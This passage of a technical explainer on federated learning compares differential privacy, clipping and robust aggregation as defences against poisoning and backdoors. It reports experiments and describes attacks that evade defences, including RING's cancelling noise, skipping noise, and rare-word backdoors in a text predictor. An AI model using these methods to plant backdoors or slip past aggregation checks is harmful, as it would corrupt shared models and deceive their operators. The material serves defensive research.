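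The standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the local noise from 1,000 clients adds up to about 32 times one client's noise, not 1,000 times. Distributed noise is as accurate as central noise and does not require a trusted server, so it is well suited to secure aggregation.

### How privacy limits an attacker

Clipping is a norm bound, so differentially private training already includes one poisoning defence. The noise adds a guarantee that a norm bound alone can't give. Start with honest training and replace nobody, but add malicious clients one at a time. With δ = 0, each addition multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so m malicious clients multiply it by at most

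e^(mε)

For ε = 1, the maximum factor by which attackers can raise the probability of an outcome, ignoring δ, is 2.7 for one attacker and 148 for five. If honest training had a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor, one attacker could raise that to 0.27 per cent and five could raise it to 15 per cent. With ten attackers the factor is about 22,000, so the bound no longer limits the chance of this backdoor. The δ also grows, by a factor of 86 for five attackers.

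The bound holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. But m counts every malicious client that takes part at any point in training, and ε covers all rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who controls 10,000 phones.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this idea into certificates for individual predictions. Suppose that, over many training runs with fresh noise, the model gives an input its correct label with probability p and the likeliest wrong label with probability p′. Attackers can divide p by at most e^(mε) and multiply p′ by at most e^(mε). For δ = 0, the correct label therefore stays ahead as long as

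m < ln(p / p′) / (2ε)

If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.05, this certifies the prediction against one attacker when ε is 1 and against 14 when ε is 0.1. But the smaller ε needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate. If that noise lowers p to 0.5 and raises p′ to 0.2, the prediction is certified against only four attackers. With still more noise, the two labels become equally likely and the prediction can no longer be certified.

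In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues could certify the most predictions with moderately strong privacy, and fewer when privacy was stronger still. The model also tolerated fewer attackers when clients had very different data. A second kind of certificate, a lower limit on how far an attack falls short of its goal, always improved with more privacy.

### Noise against backdoors in experiments

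In the digit experiments by Sun and colleagues, a norm bound of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but combining the same bound with a little noise weakened the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy. They called this combination "weak" differential privacy because the noise was too small to give clients meaningful privacy.

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the test with enough noise to provide real privacy. Each round used 24 of the 2,400 clients, always including one attacker. The backdoor made the model read any digit with a white pixel in the corner as a 0.

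| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Norm bound of 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Norm bound of 5 with weak noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Norm bound of 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) | 10% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

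Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm bounds or weak noise. On the digit data, that conclusion depends on comparing differential privacy with a norm bound of 5. A bound of 3 was almost as effective as the best private model and reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points less. The local and central values of ε aren't comparable, because local differential privacy protected single examples and central differential privacy protected whole clients.

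Their other results are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, central noise with ε = 2.8 reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90 to 8 per cent. In a word predictor trained on Reddit comments, even ε = 1.2 only reduced the success rates of three backdoors from about 80 per cent to between 39 and 50 per cent.

Clipping may protect against backdoors more than noise does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, because the attack needs a model far from the current one. Backdoors triggered by rare inputs are again harder to stop. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a backdoor that changes only the parameters for rare words. It still worked about 75 per cent of the time, even with enough noise to noticeably reduce the model's performance on its main task.

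Another weakness of local noise is that attackers can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that when only honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no noise at all, because the noise weakened only the honest updates.

A server that can see individual updates might notice which clients add no noise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six defences that inspect updates, including Krum and FLAME. Adding the noise hid attackers, but their backdoors were weaker than those of attackers who skipped it and were easier to detect.

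They then designed an attack, RING, that avoids this choice. Two or more attackers add noise that disguises each of their updates but cancels when the server combines them, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Across four datasets, RING's backdoors worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average against the six defences. A system that filters updates should therefore do so before anyone adds noise, which is possible inside secure hardware or on secret-shared data.

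### Why noise upsets robust rules

Robust rules such as Krum work best when honest updates are close together, and the noise added for differential privacy pushes them apart. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates has a length of about s√d. In a model with a million parameters, noise that is small in every coordinate can therefore be much longer than the update it is added to.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out when the usual proofs of robustness still hold. Each client averages the gradients of b examples, where no gradient is longer than G, and adds its own noise. The proofs require

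√(V + 8d · G² · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

Here V is the variance of the honest gradients before noise, g is the true gradient, and k depends on the rule and the share of malicious clients. The second term under the root comes from the noise and grows with d. Since the norm of g is at most G, a large model can satisfy the condition only with large batches or very few attackers. The table shows how the requirements grow for n clients, m of them malicious, with ε and δ fixed.

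| Rule | What the proof needs |
|---|---|
| Krum, median | b of at least the order of √(nd) |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | m/n of at most the order of b / (√d + b) |
| Trimmed mean | m/n of at most the order of b² / (d + b²) |

Minimum-diameter averaging keeps the n − m updates that lie closest together and averages them. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues say it needs batches of more than 5,000 examples. If the constants in their formula are included, each client would need about 17,000 examples per step, with ε close to 1 in each step, δ of one in a million and a tenth of clients malicious.

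This condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so failing it shows only that the standard proof no longer works. A second theorem covers every rule that meets their definition of robustness. It assumes that honest clients draw examples from the same distribution, that gradients have bounded length and variance, and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards like a bowl. After T steps, the error can be of the order of

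d · log(1/δ) / (T · b² · ε²)

Without privacy, the same method has an error of order 1/T, whatever the size of the model.

The conflict appeared even in a 69-parameter model that detects phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 50, the model tolerated either noise or an attack alone, but the two together noticeably reduced the protection. With batches of 500, it tolerated both together.

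Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, separated the cost of combining the two from the cost of each alone. They proved that if every client protects its own examples from the server and fewer than half the clients are malicious, the error must be at least of the order of

d / (ε² · n · r²) + (m/n) · 1 / (ε² · r²) + (m/n) · H²

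where r is the number of examples per client and H measures how much honest clients' data differ. Privacy alone causes the first term and attackers alone cause the third. The second is the extra cost of having both, and it is only m/d times the first. With ten attackers and a million parameters, that is one part in 100,000.

So most of the trouble with large models comes from local noise and from rules that handle it badly. With medians, the second term is larger by a factor of d. Allouah and colleagues matched the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth and strongly convex losses. Their rule averages the n − m updates that vary least along their direction of greatest variation. But finding those updates requires comparing every possible choice of n − m clients, which is about 17 trillion choices when ten of 100 clients are attackers.

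The proof of the lower bound also assumes very strict privacy. With 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, ε must be below about 0.007. The researchers say they could drop this condition and get a slightly weaker bound. In both versions, the privacy terms shrink with the square of r, so hospitals with thousands of records can tolerate local noise far more easily than phones with a few dozen.

However, privacy and robustness reinforce each other when clients trust the server and only the published model needs protection, as shown in 2022 work cited by Allouah and colleagues. A robust estimate barely moves when one input changes, so a little noise can hide that input. For example, replacing the 100 in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100 with any other number leaves the median at 3. Conversely, a private estimate can't depend much on a few inputs, so a few attackers can't change it much. The conflict therefore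 comes mainly from adding noise before the robust rule runs.

### How local noise strengthens a lie

Local noise also gives attackers more influence over simple averages. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains this with a survey in which every answer is 1 or −1. Suppose each person sends the true answer 55 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, which gives local privacy with ε of about 0.2. The average message is then a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies it by ten, which also multiplies the effect of any false message by ten.

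That also multiplies the effect of a false message by ten. If ten people in a survey of 1,000 change their messages from −1 to 1, the estimate rises by 0.2. If they lie about their answers but randomise them as instructed, it rises by only 0.02 on average.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that, under local differential privacy, m attackers among n clients can add an error of at least the order of m/(εn) to any protocol in which clients send their messages without further interaction. Attackers who only lie about their data add an error of the order of m/n. The best protocols for averaging gradients come close to the m/(εn) bound. For word frequencies, the error is larger and also grows with roughly the square root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring constants, attackers who make up 1 per cent of clients could make the frequencies of 10,000 words meaningless at ε = 1.

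They recommend either enforcing the randomisation, for instance by attesting the client's software, or using cryptography to get the effect of central noise. Distributed noise under secure aggregation takes the cryptographic approach, but then the server can't see whether a client added its share of the noise.

### Norm proofs for noisy updates

RoFL and its successors prove that the vector a client submits is short. Under distributed differential privacy, that vector includes noise. With 1,000 clients, a clipping limit of 1 and a total noise of 1 per coordinate, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.032. Over a million coordinates, the length of this noise is

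0.032 × √1,000,000 ≈ 32

An honest client's noisy update is therefore about 32 times as long as the clipping limit, so a bound on the update's length has to be about 32 times looser than it would be without noise. A malicious client can omit the noise and use the full length the bound allows for poison. In general, the length of a client's noise is √(d/n) times the standard deviation of the total noise.

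| Parameters | 100 clients | 1,000 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

The looser bound also makes the guarantee from the noise useless. The total noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any one direction. An attacker's update can move the total by 1 if it is properly clipped, which the noise partly conceals, but an update of length 32 can move it by 32 standard deviations. This attacker counts as 32 clients in the group bound, so with ε = 1 the factor rises from 2.7 to about 79 trillion.

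A limit on each coordinate is no better. The largest of a million noise values is about five standard deviations, or 0.16, so the limit has to be at least that high to let honest updates through. It would then also allow a vector with 0.16 in every coordinate, which has a length of 160.

### Making clients add the right noise

A client can prove the bound before adding noise, but an attacker can then put the poison in the noise. In this scheme, the client commits to its update and its noise separately, proves that the update's length is within the original bound of 1, and proves that it submitted the sum of the two. Limiting the noise's length to 32 leaves the attacker as much room for poison as before.

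The client has to show that it didn't choose the noise, because checking that the noise looks random wouldn't be enough either. Two attackers could use RING's method to send vectors that each look like noise but add up to a backdoor.

One way to generate the noise is for the client to commit to a secret seed before the server publishes a random number. The client then combines the two and expands the result into noise. The client can't steer the noise because it fixed the seed first, and the server can't remove the noise because it doesn't know the seed. But the client must prove in zero knowledge that it expanded the result correctly into a million normally distributed values. Lycklama and colleagues rejected a similar proof for RoFL's masks as too slow.

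It is easier to let somebody else add the noise. Secure hardware can clip the updates, add them up and then add noise, as in Google's keyboard system. In a two-server system, the servers can check the norm of the shared update with PINE, and each can add noise to its own total before publishing it. If each adds the full amount, clients stay protected when one server is dishonest and subtracts its own noise. The total noise then has a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1. A malicious server could add poison instead of noise, but these systems already trust both servers to report correct totals. (PINE's own differentially private variant uses noise for a different purpose, to make the norm check cheaper.)

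Clients that omit noise also endanger the others' privacy. If a third of 1,000 clients leave it out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls from 1 to 0.82. Clients that drop out or tell the server what noise they added have the same effect. Honest clients can compensate by adding more noise from the start, with a standard deviation of 0.039 instead of 0.032 per coordinate. But any bound on the noisy updates then has to be looser still, and if every client is honest, the total is noisier than necessary.

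A client can also add far too much noise, which damages the model without looking like a targeted attack. Limiting the length of the noise vector keeps random noise from one client close to the amount an honest client would add, though it doesn't stop deliberate poisoning.

### CafCor and noise that cancels

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduces CafCor, which lets an untrusted server run a robust rule on noisy updates. Each pair of clients adds normally distributed noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Clients can also add a little independent noise, which does not cancel. Each update is then about as noisy as under local differential privacy, but the sum is much less noisy.

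The server receives the noisy updates individually and repeatedly finds the direction in which they vary most. Each time, it reduces the weight of updates that lie far along that direction, and it finally uses the weighted average with the least variation. This method suits noisy updates because random noise spreads over all directions, while an attack has to push in a particular one. The method needs at most 2m repetitions for m attackers, so it avoids the trillions of comparisons that the earlier rule requires.

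The table gives the main error term for strongly convex losses under client-level differential privacy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These terms apply when the model has more parameters than there are clients.

| Method | Error | Relative to central noise, 100 clients and 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Central noise, no attackers | d / (n²ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor | (m + 1) · d / (n²ε²) | 6 |
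| Local noise, no attackers | d / (nε²) | 100 |

In tests with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothing. This matched the accuracy of training with central noise and no attackers, while training with local noise rarely exceeded 30 per cent. When the attackers also told the server their seeds, accuracy on digits fell by 8 per cent.

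The privacy in these tests was very weak, however. The total ε was between 26 and 40 for training that lasted only 30 steps. At ε = 26.4, the factor e^ε is about 290 billion, so the formal guarantee means almost nothing. The attacks were also untargeted, so the tests don't show whether CafCor stops backdoors.

### GISKARD and medians by counting

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) adds differential privacy noise inside a secure computation, without a server. Small committees of participants, arranged in a tree, use a series of yes-or-no queries to compute a noisy median for each parameter.

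Suppose the values lie between −8 and 8 and the median is 3. The committees first count how many participants have a value of at most 0. Fewer than half do, so the median is between 0 and 8. More than half have a value of at most 4, so it is between 0 and 4. Two more counts narrow it to between 2 and 3. The committees add noise to each count before revealing it.

The protocol checks that every answer is 0 or 1, so an attacker can change a count by at most 1, however extreme its update is. With 100 attackers among 1,000 participants and no noise, the result stays between about the 45th and 56th percentiles of the honest values. The full protocol tolerates up to a quarter of participants being malicious. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants and report that the busiest participant sent almost a thousand times less data than in the closest competing system.

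GISKARD probably needs very large groups if the model is also large, because one participant can affect the counts for every parameter. If a single round's privacy budget (ε of about 8.4 and δ of one in a million) is divided equally among a million parameters, with 16 questions each, the paper's formula gives every count noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800. An error of that size hardly moves the median among a million participants, but would completely obscure the count among 1,000.
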